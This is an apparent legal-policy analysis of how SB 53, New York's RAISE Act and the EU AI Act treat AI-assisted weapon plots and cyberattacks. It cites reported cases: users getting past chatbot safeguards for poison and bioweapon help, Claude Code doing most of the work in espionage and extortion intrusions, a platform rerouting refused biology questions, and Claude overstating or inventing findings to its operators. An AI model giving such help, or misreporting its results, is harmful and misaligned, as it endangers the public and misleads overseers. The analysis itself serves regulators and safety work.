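A developer need not count the risk from information its model gives out if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse its model's answer on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have given the same one. This fits the advice of the expert group that SB 53 drew on. According to the Assembly committee, the group recommended that lawmakers focus on *marginal risk*, the risk that these models add to what older technologies such as search engines already allowed.

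The word "form" is difficult to apply because the separate facts behind a weapon may all be available in journals and textbooks, but a model can select the relevant ones, put them in order and adapt them to the user's equipment. The committee makes this distinction when it contrasts a search engine that leads a person to material about deadly pathogens with a model that guides the person through making one. The exclusion therefore doesn't necessarily apply just because each fact was public. It probably applies if the model repeated a published protocol, but probably not if the model spent days diagnosing why the user's own experiments had failed.

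The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution. Neither law defines "materially". The material contribution test may differ from the but-for test in the European Commission's draft guidance, because a model could contribute heavily to an attack that would have happened anyway. For example, a ransomware gang might have a model write all of its malware when it could have written the malware itself.

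The exclusions apply only to categories that depend on catastrophic risk. If someone steals a model's weights and a person is injured as a result, the developer must report the incident even if the stolen model provided only publicly available information.

### How much harm must follow

The least clear words in the definition are "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". They could mean that the harm itself must exceed the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, or that any harm is enough if it came from a catastrophic risk.

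Suppose a man uses expert-level help from a frontier model to produce a contagious pathogen and releases it in a railway station. Through luck and quick treatment, only three people die and ten more fall seriously ill. On the high-threshold reading, this is not a critical safety incident, because 13 casualties are too few. On the any-harm reading, it is one, because the release created a real risk of more than 50 casualties and three people died from it.

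The high-threshold reading follows the wording more closely. A risk materialises when the thing people feared happens. If engineers warn that a river may rise by ten metres and it rises by two, most people would not say that the risk had materialised. The other categories of incident also support this reading. The categories for stolen weights and loss of control each state a low threshold, "death or bodily injury", but the catastrophic-risk category states none, most likely because the drafters thought the defined term already supplied one. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary of the law, describes this kind of incident simply as "a materialization of catastrophic risks".

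The best argument for the any-harm reading is the law's purpose. In its findings, the California Legislature describes incident reports as a way to inform authorities promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks", and the Assembly committee hoped that they would allow action before harms escalated into catastrophes. If reports were due only after more than 50 people had been killed or seriously injured, they would often come too late for that. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, while New York's article has no such requirement.

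The high-threshold reading also has odd results. A developer would have to report a single broken arm caused by a model that had escaped control, but not three deaths from a biological weapon that a model had helped to make. The legislature may have regarded loss of control as important evidence at any scale, but a successful biological attack seems no less informative. Goodwin's paraphrase, "harm resulting from a catastrophic risk", leaves out materialisation and so fits the any-harm reading better, though a summary is weak evidence of what the law means.

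Even on the any-harm reading, not every attack with a listed weapon would count. Suppose the man had instead put a toxin into three colleagues' coffee. The developer could argue that there was no catastrophic risk because the plan never threatened more than 50 people. A regulator could reply that the risk came from deploying a model able to give such help to anyone, and the statutory definition does refer to the risk from a developer's "deployment" of a model. The developer has the better argument, because the definition also requires the casualties to come from a single incident, and the regulator's approach would cover almost any poisoning with expert help from a model.

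The Assembly committee wrote in its analysis that a developer must notify law enforcement of a critical incident "such as the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". This example goes further than either reading, because it doesn't require anyone to have released the weapon or fallen ill. A court should not rely on it to treat harmless misuse as reportable, since the rule on urgent notification applies only to critical safety incidents, and the relevant category requires "harm". A court can use a committee's analysis to choose between two possible meanings of a phrase, but should not use it to remove a word. The example is better evidence for the any-harm reading, since it suggests that the committee did not expect developers to wait for a mass-casualty event.

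On balance, the high-threshold reading is a slightly better interpretation of the text. But a large developer that knew of the three deaths would take a considerable risk by relying on it. The report would be exempt from public-records requests, and an unlawful failure to file one could cost up to $1 million in California. The choice between the readings also matters for autonomous cyberattacks. If an agent could have destroyed $2 billion of property but was stopped after destroying $5 million, the incident would be reportable only under the any-harm reading.

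### How New York dropped its broader definition

New York's original bill would have covered some misuse that harmed nobody. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that passed in June 2025, defined a *safety incident* as either a known case of "critical harm" or one of four other kinds of event. Such an event counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four kinds were:

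- autonomous behaviour by a model that no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

Suppose a user bypasses a model's safeguards and gets detailed, accurate help with a nerve agent. The company then bans him, and nobody is hurt. Under the June text, this would probably have been a safety incident, either as unauthorised use or as a critical failure of controls. The company would have had to ask what the episode showed about the danger of its model, much as it does when it reassesses risk. If the model had refused every request, the user's intentions alone would hardly have demonstrated an increased risk.

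The June text left important terms undefined, including "unauthorized use", which might have meant any breach of a company's terms of service, or only use by someone with no right of access, such as a thief with a stolen account. Under the broader meaning, a company that bans millions of accounts in six months would have had to decide which cases demonstrated an increased risk and report them within 72 hours. Nearly all would have failed the requirement of demonstrable evidence, but companies could reasonably have disagreed about the rest.

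In the New York State Senate's text of the amendments, both the category of unauthorised use and the test of demonstrable evidence are gone. The changes did not all make the law narrower, however:

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more people | More than 50 people |
| Financial threshold | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
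| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Crimes by a model acting alone | Any New York crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Harm that a human inflicts | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | No separate test |
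| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Events that harm nobody | Four kinds, if they demonstrate increased risk | Only a model's deception of its developer |

Under the June text's rule on harm that a human inflicts, a developer could have argued that a terrorist's attack was not a probable consequence of releasing its model, or that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented it. Gluck notes that the amended act drops this language. A developer therefore has fewer arguments against reporting a mass-casualty attack, but it no longer has to report the failed safeguard that might have given warning of one.

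Governor Hochul's signing memo gave a general reason for the rewrite, objecting that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. This is a fair criticism of "unauthorized use", but the category seems to have disappeared because the negotiators started from California's text, not because anyone made a detailed case against it. The legislators won back the 72-hour limit and the duty to report on a reasonable belief, as Route Fifty reported, but not the broader definition.

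Under the amended act's "reasonable belief" standard, a developer must report once it knows enough to believe reasonably that a critical safety incident *has occurred*. This lowers the standard of proof, but a belief that someone might be hurt in the future is still not enough. Gluck's comparison states that the act requires "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk and can require action without confirmed harm. The first claim describes the June bill, not the amended act. The second is correct only in that a developer may have to report before it has confirmed the harm it believes has happened.

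### What still differs between the two states

New York's act applies only to models with some connection to the state. SB 53 has no such express limit, and Morrison Foerster suggests that it may therefore apply outside California. The difference is small for public chatbots, since a model that New Yorkers can use online is almost certainly deployed in New York, but a model that a company uses only inside its California offices could fall outside New York's act. The harm does not have to occur in New York. If a user in Texas kills 60 people with a chemical weapon that a model available in New York helped him make, the developer must report in New York as well.

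New York also has a shorter deadline than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a higher maximum penalty. Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation, but New York can fine it up to $3 million for each later one. New York's June 2025 bill would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. Only California encourages reports about smaller models.

Neither act expressly addresses models that someone else has modified. Governor Hochul's memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of its knowledge. The amended act does not include this provision, but the memo suggests that the governor expected such incidents to be reportable. This matters for companies that publish their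 models' weights and cannot see how people use them.

The most important difference for the future is who can make rules. The DFS office may adopt any regulations it needs to implement New York's act. DWT points out that Cal OES has no comparable power. It may only designate federal reporting standards that developers can follow instead of the state's. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would take a new law.

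The DFS office cannot change the statutory definition either, but it could say which reading of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" it will apply. The act also allows it to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive list of examples includes information after a critical safety incident and copies of safety frameworks, so the office might be able to require some information about serious misuse that harmed nobody. Developers would probably object that this restores by regulation what the legislature removed in the rewrite, and a court would have to decide how far the general wording extends.

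## Case: a user seeks help with a weapon and is stopped

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for help with a biological or chemical weapon. The model may refuse. If it helps, the developer or the police may catch the person before they make anything, or after they make the weapon but before they use it. Or the person may release it and injure a few people. The developer probably has nothing to report unless the weapon injures someone, and even then only the EU's law clearly requires a report.

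| What happens | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The model refuses and the developer bans the account | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| (b) The safeguards fail and the user gets expert-level help, but someone catches him before he makes anything | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| (c) He makes the agent, and police arrest him before he releases it | Not reportable, unless making it caused serious harm | Not reportable |
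| (d) He releases it and injures a few people | Reportable if an injury is serious and the model probably contributed | Reportable only on a disputed reading of the definition |

The verdicts under the RAISE Act apply only once the Act is in force, and all the verdicts assume that the model is above the relevant computing threshold.

### When the model refuses

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries the company does not serve. It banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days. Anthropic also told government authorities and other AI companies what it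 had found.

None of the three laws required Anthropic to tell anyone about the refused request, because it harmed nobody. Anthropic says it does not claim that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. The laws would not require a report even if a terrorist had made the same request and been refused, because none of their definitions depends on the user's intentions.

The verdict is complicated by the operator's change to the platform, which sent biology questions to more permissive models using code that Claude largely wrote. If one of those models later helped someone cause an outbreak, Claude would have contributed indirectly, and the AI Act covers harm that an incident "indirectly" leads to. But rerouting a refused question is ordinary programming, which the operator could probably have done without Claude. The provider of the model that answered would have a much clearer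 duty to report.

Developers set their own rules for when to report users to the police. OpenAI may notify law enforcement in "egregious cases" of biological misuse, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. Anthropic writes that it would report a user who openly stated an intention to cause harm, but that sophisticated users seldom state one. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) describes a criminal case that began when Anthropic told the police about a user's alleged threat of a mass shooting.

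### When the safeguards fail

Something close to step (b) seems to have happened many times. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into users who had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Specialists in biology and terrorism reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real.

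According to Kim (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, one user asked ChatGPT early this year how to make ricin, a highly toxic substance, and said it was for killing their parents. ChatGPT reportedly gave detailed instructions.

Step (b) is about as good a warning as a regulator could get, because it reveals a willing attacker and a way around the safeguards while there is still time to act. It could also help a regulator check a developer's judgement. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because the model could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, yet OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. A regulator that had seen the worst exchanges could have asked OpenAI why it lowered the rating.

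Under the AI Act, a failed refusal is a malfunction, but it is a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to a listed harm. A user's gaining dangerous knowledge is not a listed harm. The word "indirectly" allows a longer chain of causes, but the harm must still occur.

A more ingenious argument is based on fundamental rights. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, and the Code of Practice, in Zacherl's copy, links its aims to a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. If the safeguards were inadequate, the provider has arguably infringed an obligation meant to protect fundamental rights, and such an infringement is one of the four listed harms.

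However, this argument reverses cause and effect. Article 3(49) requires the malfunction to lead to the infringement, but here the infringement, if there was one, led to the malfunction. The argument would also make almost any breach of the Act's safety rules a serious incident, so the other three harms would add little. Nor does one successful bypass prove a breach, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate risks, not to eliminate them.

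In California and New York, step (b) comes closer to qualifying. Expert-level help with creating a biological weapon is on the list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic, so a regulator could argue that the risk began to materialise as soon as the model gave that help. But the definition still requires "harm resulting from" the materialisation, and calling the bypass a loss of control doesn't remove that requirement.

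Legislators had some reason to draw the line at harm. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Someone developing a vaccine can ask the same question as someone developing a weapon, so a duty to report every worrying exchange would produce many reports about vaccine developers. This argument is stronger against reporting all suspicious questions than against reporting step (b), where the model has given expert-level help with a weapon. A regulator could manage "hundreds" of such cases, even if all of them qualified.

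### When police find the weapon first

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men over an alleged plot to use ricin. India's National Investigation Agency has since charged three people with planning mass poisonings in public places, according to Rediff's *NIA charges Hyderabad doctor among 3 in ISIS bioterror conspiracy case* (2026). The doctor allegedly turned his home into a secret laboratory. He used ChatGPT and search engines, according to WaterISAC's *Indago Assessment Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), but a handler also gave him instructions.

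Even if ChatGPT had given him crucial help, OpenAI would have had no serious incident to report under the AI Act, because possessing a weapon does not in itself harm anyone. There would be a serious incident if the maker seriously poisoned himself, or if making the weapon seriously contaminated a building or the soil around it. A signatory to the Code that learned of the arrest from the news would therefore need to find out whether making the weapon had hurt anyone.

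Ricin is listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Deccan Herald's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bioterror plot* (2026) notes. A plot to poison crowds with it therefore involves the kind of weapon the state laws cover and could plausibly threaten more than 50 people, leaving actual harm as the only missing element.

The rule on urgent warnings has the same gap. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he has finished making a nerve agent and will release it tomorrow. The risk is imminent, but there is no critical safety incident because nobody has been hurt yet, so the act does not require the developer to call the police. The developer would almost certainly call them anyway, and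 other laws might require it to.

### When a few people are hurt

At step (d), the AI Act usually requires a report, because one victim who needs a hospital stay is enough. If everyone exposed has mild symptoms and goes home the same day, the provider could argue that no one's health was seriously harmed. But this would be a weak reason not to report a chemical attack, because symptoms may appear late and the provider will rarely have the victims' medical records.

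Under both state laws, reportability depends on whether the harm itself must exceed the catastrophic threshold or any harm from a catastrophic risk is enough. Under either reading, the attack must have created a risk on that scale, and most poisonings don't create one. KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Teenager in Pakistan arrested after allegedly using AI for poison guidance* each describe an alleged plot against one person, in the second case the suspect's father.

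This matters for the ChatGPT cases because, as Pearl notes, OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons. If the typical user wanted to poison one or two people, most of these plots would have fallen outside both state laws even if they had succeeded. Under the AI Act, each death or serious injury that a model contributed to would have been reportable.

### If the weapon is an ordinary explosive

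On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity.

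No reporting duty in the three laws applied at the time. If the same thing happened now, neither state law would require a report, because conventional bombs are not on their lists of weapons and a human planned and carried out the attack.

The AI Act doesn't distinguish between kinds of weapon. The soldier's death would probably not count, because he died from a self-inflicted gunshot, and the injuries might be too minor to count. The clearest listed harm would be the destruction of the truck, which belonged to someone else. The provider would then have to ask whether ChatGPT's answers had contributed to the explosion.

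A deadlier case in India shows how hard that can be. Prosecutors have charged several people over a car bomb that killed 11 near Delhi's Red Fort. Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports that one of the accused asked ChatGPT how to build explosive rockets and tested some in a forest. The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’* adds that he also used YouTube and was guided by another of the accused.

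Eleven deaths easily satisfy the AI Act's harm requirement if the Act covers harm outside the EU, as it does on a literal reading. But ChatGPT's help must also have made a difference, and the man asked about rockets, while the bomb was in a car. If nothing he learned from ChatGPT went into the car bomb, the deaths would have happened the same way without it, and there would be no serious incident. If his research helped the group mix or set off the explosive, there probably would be one, even if the help passed through an accomplice, because the Act covers harm caused "indirectly".

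The state laws' list of weapons also excludes much larger conventional weapons. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. Even if one of these missiles killed 500 people, the deaths would probably not count as a critical safety incident, because the group was directing the work. The same software on a missile with a chemical warhead might count, if guiding the missile qualifies as helping with the "release" of a chemical weapon.

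### Whether the information was already public

OpenAI's statement about Las Vegas was a public defence, but it would also be a legal argument under the state laws, which exclude risks from publicly available information. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, lawmakers added this exclusion as they narrowed the bill. The exclusion would probably cover general facts about explosives, if explosives were on the laws' list of weapons.

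The exclusion is harder to apply to the ChatGPT exchanges about biological weapons. Pearl suggests that, for now, reliable books are probably more dangerous than AI models. If a model repeats a recipe from such a book, the exclusion applies, however accurate the recipe is. An expert's judgment that an answer was "deadly accurate" therefore shows that it was dangerous, but not that the model added anything.

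However, the Journal also described ChatGPT "patiently" giving instructions that a high-school student could follow. A developer could argue that simple instructions are not "expert-level assistance" and probably came from public sources. A regulator could reply that an expert tutor's job is to make a difficult procedure simple enough for a teenager, and that ChatGPT, unlike a book, can answer questions when the user gets stuck.

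The exclusion does not fit Anthropic's more advanced cases well. In about an hour, one user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The model supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design, which are unlikely to exist in a similar form elsewhere, even if every paper behind them is public. Other researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and other compounds by computer, and a new compound would not be in any textbook. None of these cases is known to have involved a weapon, but they suggest that the exclusion will protect developers less as models do more original work.

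The AI Act has no such exclusion, but public availability still matters to causation, which depends on what the particular user would have done without the model. If the Las Vegas bomber would have found the same facts with a search engine and built the same bomb, the model probably did not cause the explosion. It may have if the facts were in an obscure journal that he would never have found. A state regulator would only have to ask whether the public could get the facts.

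### Who can prove uplift within days

At step (d), and in any case where someone has been hurt, the developer has to judge how much the model helped. Scientists disagree about this even for chatbots in general. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* cites a study in which ChatGPT outperformed most expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work, but also quotes scientists who warn that making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated practice. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers likewise insist that the examples in published tests of their chatbots do not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

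A test score can't show what happened in a particular attack. The best evidence would be a conversation that matches what the police find. For example, the user describes a failed attempt, the model identifies the mistake, and the seized material shows that he corrected it. An unusual choice that appears in both the model's advice and the weapon would also be strong evidence. The user's search history, books and messages matter too, because they show what he already knew and who else was helping him. In the Gujarat case, instructions from a handler would make it hard to attribute any success to ChatGPT.

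The developer has the conversations and can sometimes assess them quickly. Anthropic studied thousands of messages from a researcher working on bird flu and estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical. In the Yemen case, it could also connect the chats to a physical test. The group fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. But a developer has an interest in finding that its own model gave little uplift, and outsiders can rarely check its estimate without the transcripts.

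The police have the material and the suspect's devices, but may also need time. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reports that, days after the Gujarat arrests, investigators were still trying to work out how pure, and therefore how lethal, the ricin was. They also did not know how the suspects had planned to use it. A controlled comparison, in which similar people attempt a harmless version of the task with and without the model, would be more rigorous but could not be finished in days.

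None of the three laws requires an independent expert to decide the question before a report is due, so the developer makes the first judgement. Neither the Code nor New York's act lets it wait for proof, but in New York it may file an amended report when it learns more. If a weapon has seriously hurt someone and the chats contain detailed help with that weapon, a provider that waits for laboratory results before telling the AI Office will probably be too late.

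## Case: cyber operations stopped at different stages

A developer usually sees more of a cyberattack than of a poisoning, because the model may carry out much of the attack itself. In 2025, Anthropic described two such operations in detail, one by spies and one by an extortionist. Based on the published facts, neither would have been reportable in California or New York, even if the state laws had been in force. Under the EU AI Act, the answer depends mostly on whether a serious break-in counts as a serious incident by itself.

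### The espionage campaign and the extortion operation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which can run commands as well as write code. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as scanning networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data.

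People chose the targets and then intervened at a few points. They approved the move from scanning a network to breaking in, approved the use of stolen passwords to get further into it, and decided which data to take and keep. In one of Anthropic's two examples, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network, while an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator's review took 5 to 20 minutes.

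In the extortion operation, a cybercriminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) lists healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution among the victims. The criminal copied patient records, social security numbers and bank details and threatened to publish them, instead of encrypting the victims' systems as a ransomware gang would. Claude analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

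Both operations took place before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they serve as test cases for the state laws, not as possible breaches of them. The extortion operation also seems to predate the EU duty, which began on 2 August 2025. The Hacker News (2025) dates the operation to July, and Anthropic's later paper dates its discovery to June.

The espionage campaign came after the EU duty began, but the duty may not have applied to it. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, and Anthropic does not name the Claude model that the hackers used. The Commission also had no power to enforce the duty at the time and had not published its reporting template.

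Anthropic says it notified "relevant authorities" of the espionage campaign but does not name them. In the extortion case, it mentions only sharing technical details with "key partners". There is no public sign that it reported either operation to the AI Office, but a company can file a report without announcing it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes later cases that test the laws better, because it covers a period when the EU duty applied and, from January, SB 53 did too. The largest thefts it describes involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money for not leaking it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into companies that supply software to other businesses, taking data belonging to roughly 200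 customers of one supplier and reaching thousands of customers of another.

### Verdicts at three stages

The table separates the AI Act's definition from the broad reading of the Code of Practice, under which a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even if it causes no other harm.

| Stage | AI Act's own definition | Broad reading of the Code | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped while scouting targets | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
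| Systems entered and data copied | Reportable if the theft infringes data-protection rights on a large scale | Reportable if the breach is serious | Reportable only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision and the losses (or, on a disputed reading, the risk) exceeded $1 billion |
| Victims extorted or services disrupted | Also reportable if it leads to death, serious harm to health or property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Reportable if the breach is serious | The same test, but more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would also be enough |

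### Targets that the hackers only scouted

If Anthropic had banned the spies while they were still scanning networks, none of the three laws would have required a report. Scanning causes none of the harms listed in the AI Act. The state laws do not define "cyberattack", so a regulator might apply the word to a persistent scan, but the scan would still not have harmed anyone.

Most of the roughly 30 targets may have faced only scanning or a failed attempt. The AI Office may still learn about a group's failed intrusions if others succeed, because a signatory that reports the successful ones must include related patterns, such as data on near misses.

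The aim of a failed attack doesn't affect whether it is reportable. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal operation attacked about 30 AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic found that all of them failed, so there was nothing to report about the attempt on the model. The same operation had already tricked one vendor's testing system into revealing its keys to several AI services. That intrusion succeeded, and whether it is reportable depends on what the intruders did with the keys.

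Few operations will stop at scouting, because they now move so quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes. Anthropic needed ten days to map the espionage campaign, though it banned accounts as it found them. When a developer relies on human investigators, hackers will often have taken the data before their accounts are banned.

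### Break-ins and copied data under EU law

The successful intrusions in the espionage campaign would be serious breaches by any sensible definition. The hackers got into major technology companies and government agencies. In Anthropic's database example, Claude created a hidden account they could use to return. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers passed their access to other teams, so banning their Claude accounts may not have ended the intrusions.

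On the broad reading of the Code, a signatory would therefore have to report a campaign like this one. On the narrow reading, which is the better interpretation of the Act, the breach would also have to lead to one of the four harms, and the published facts do not establish any of them. Anthropic mentions stolen passwords, system configurations and proprietary information, but does not say how many people's data the hackers took or whether any of those people were in the EU. Its duty to report would depend on what it knew, which could be much more than it published.

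It would have been hard for Anthropic to argue that its model made no difference. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the question is whether the harm would have occurred "in its concrete form" without the AI system. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, open-source tools, which a state-sponsored group can presumably use without help, but a group working entirely by hand might have broken into fewer organisations, different ones, or the same ones later. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, signatories should also put more resources into an incident the more their model was involved, and few cases will involve a model more than this one.

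A case from spring 2026 fits the Act's own definition better. A French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign-management platform. Other stolen files contained the names of party donors and members, and student applications, some from minors. The hacktivist then combined this material with data from older leaks in a searchable service on the dark web, where anyone could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name.

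Political opinions have special protection under the GDPR, and publishing them exposes people to harassment for their beliefs. A public database of political supporters also seems to meet the draft guidance's large-scale requirement. The provider could still argue that the draft's examples are all about discrimination. It could also argue that the GDPR does not bind the hacktivist, whose location Anthropic does not give, but that argument would be weak if the victims were in Europe and their software suppliers had duties to protect the data.

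Whether a data theft infringes EU data-protection obligations can depend on where it happens. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), a single attacker used AI agents to copy emergency dispatch records in Taipei and collect data from organisations in three countries. Stealing such records from a European city could infringe those obligations, but the Taipei theft probably did not, because they would not normally apply there. The location would matter much less if the attack had delayed an ambulance and led to a death, because the EU AI Act does not expressly require the death to occur in the EU.

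### Ransoms, hospitals and emergency services

An extortion demand adds little to the case for a serious incident under the AI Act. Stealing data for ransom leaves the victim with its own copy, so the victim can still use its property. Paying the ransom is a clearer loss, and the draft guidance considers how a property loss affects people's livelihoods. A $500,000 payment could force a small clinic to close, while a large company might barely notice losing $75,000. The provider would therefore need to know who paid and how much, which may not be clear from the chats.

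People whose data is stolen may suffer more than the organisations that held it. In the 2025 operation, Claude drew up "profit plans" for each victim, and one option was to extort those people directly. Anthropic does not report that the criminal did so. If such threats caused someone a serious psychological illness, that would be serious harm to health.

For harm to critical infrastructure to count as a serious incident, the Act requires a disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The attack targeted hospitals and emergency services, which are critical infrastructure, but copying their files did not disrupt them. The criminal had enough control to make ransom notes appear when victims started their computers, but Anthropic does not describe any outage, cancelled surgery or missed emergency call. On the published facts, the attack would therefore not count as this kind of harm.

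If he had instead encrypted a hospital's files and corrupted its backups, the hospital might have lost its patient records permanently, which the draft guidance would treat as an irreversible disruption. This variation is realistic, because the 2026 hacktivist planted malicious code in one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect its systems. This would not by itself make recovery impossible, but it shows that a developer should not assume that a victim with backups can recover.

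A death is the clearest harm but the hardest to trace to the attack. If the attack takes down a dispatch system for an hour and a patient dies waiting for an ambulance, the Act covers the death even though the link is indirect. The provider would have to ask whether the patient would probably have survived had the ambulance been on time. Hospitals can take months to answer such questions, but a Code signatory must report once it suspects the link "with reasonable likelihood".

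The definition of a serious incident does not cover dangerous access alone. In the ShinyHunters case, the intruders claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in the homes of the energy company's customers. Even if the claim was true, that access was not a serious incident, though there might have been one if they had used it to damage chargers or cut off supplies.

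### Whether the hackers supervised the model

The state laws' second kind of catastrophic conduct covers cyberattacks, extortion and theft, but only when the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a hacker uses a model for data extortion, its developer therefore has to work out how closely the hacker was supervising it.

The spies arguably did too little to count as meaningfully supervising Claude. In Anthropic's two examples, the operator worked for only about 3–6% as long as the model, assuming the shortest reviews went with the shortest tasks. At its peak, the model carried out several operations a second, too fast for anyone to check. In the database example, Claude had copied the password data, created the hidden account and downloaded the results before the operator reviewed anything. Anthropic describes the spies' oversight as "minimal".

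However, the operators' few decisions mattered most, because Claude would not have moved from scanning to breaking in without an operator's approval. Approving work is still supervision, even when the approval takes far less time than the work. The operators also had to check Claude's claims carefully, because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results. Anthropic's paper describes their role as "supervisory" as well as minimal.

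The wording of the laws supports this second view. "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" most naturally means that all three must be absent, and approving a break-in is at least an intervention. The espionage campaign as a whole therefore probably does not meet the test, though parts of it arguably do.

The definition requires *human* oversight but doesn't require the human to be well-intentioned. If it did, almost every crime committed with a model would count as unsupervised, and the condition would exclude very little. A regulator might still argue that oversight only counts if it restrains the model, because "human oversight" in AI policy usually means a safeguard, which a spy who approves a break-in does not provide. The California Legislature's findings give this argument some support. In them, the Legislature lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among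 the catastrophic risks and says that such risks can come from "malicious uses". The corresponding finding in the New York State Senate's text mentions neither.

Other operations range from close direction to almost none:

| Operation | What people did | Is the supervision test met? |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Directed the operation but left many choices to Claude | Probably not |
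| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Chose targets and approved each major step | Probably not |
| Theft from about 200 customers of a software supplier, 2026 | Left nearly all the work to AI agents | Arguably |
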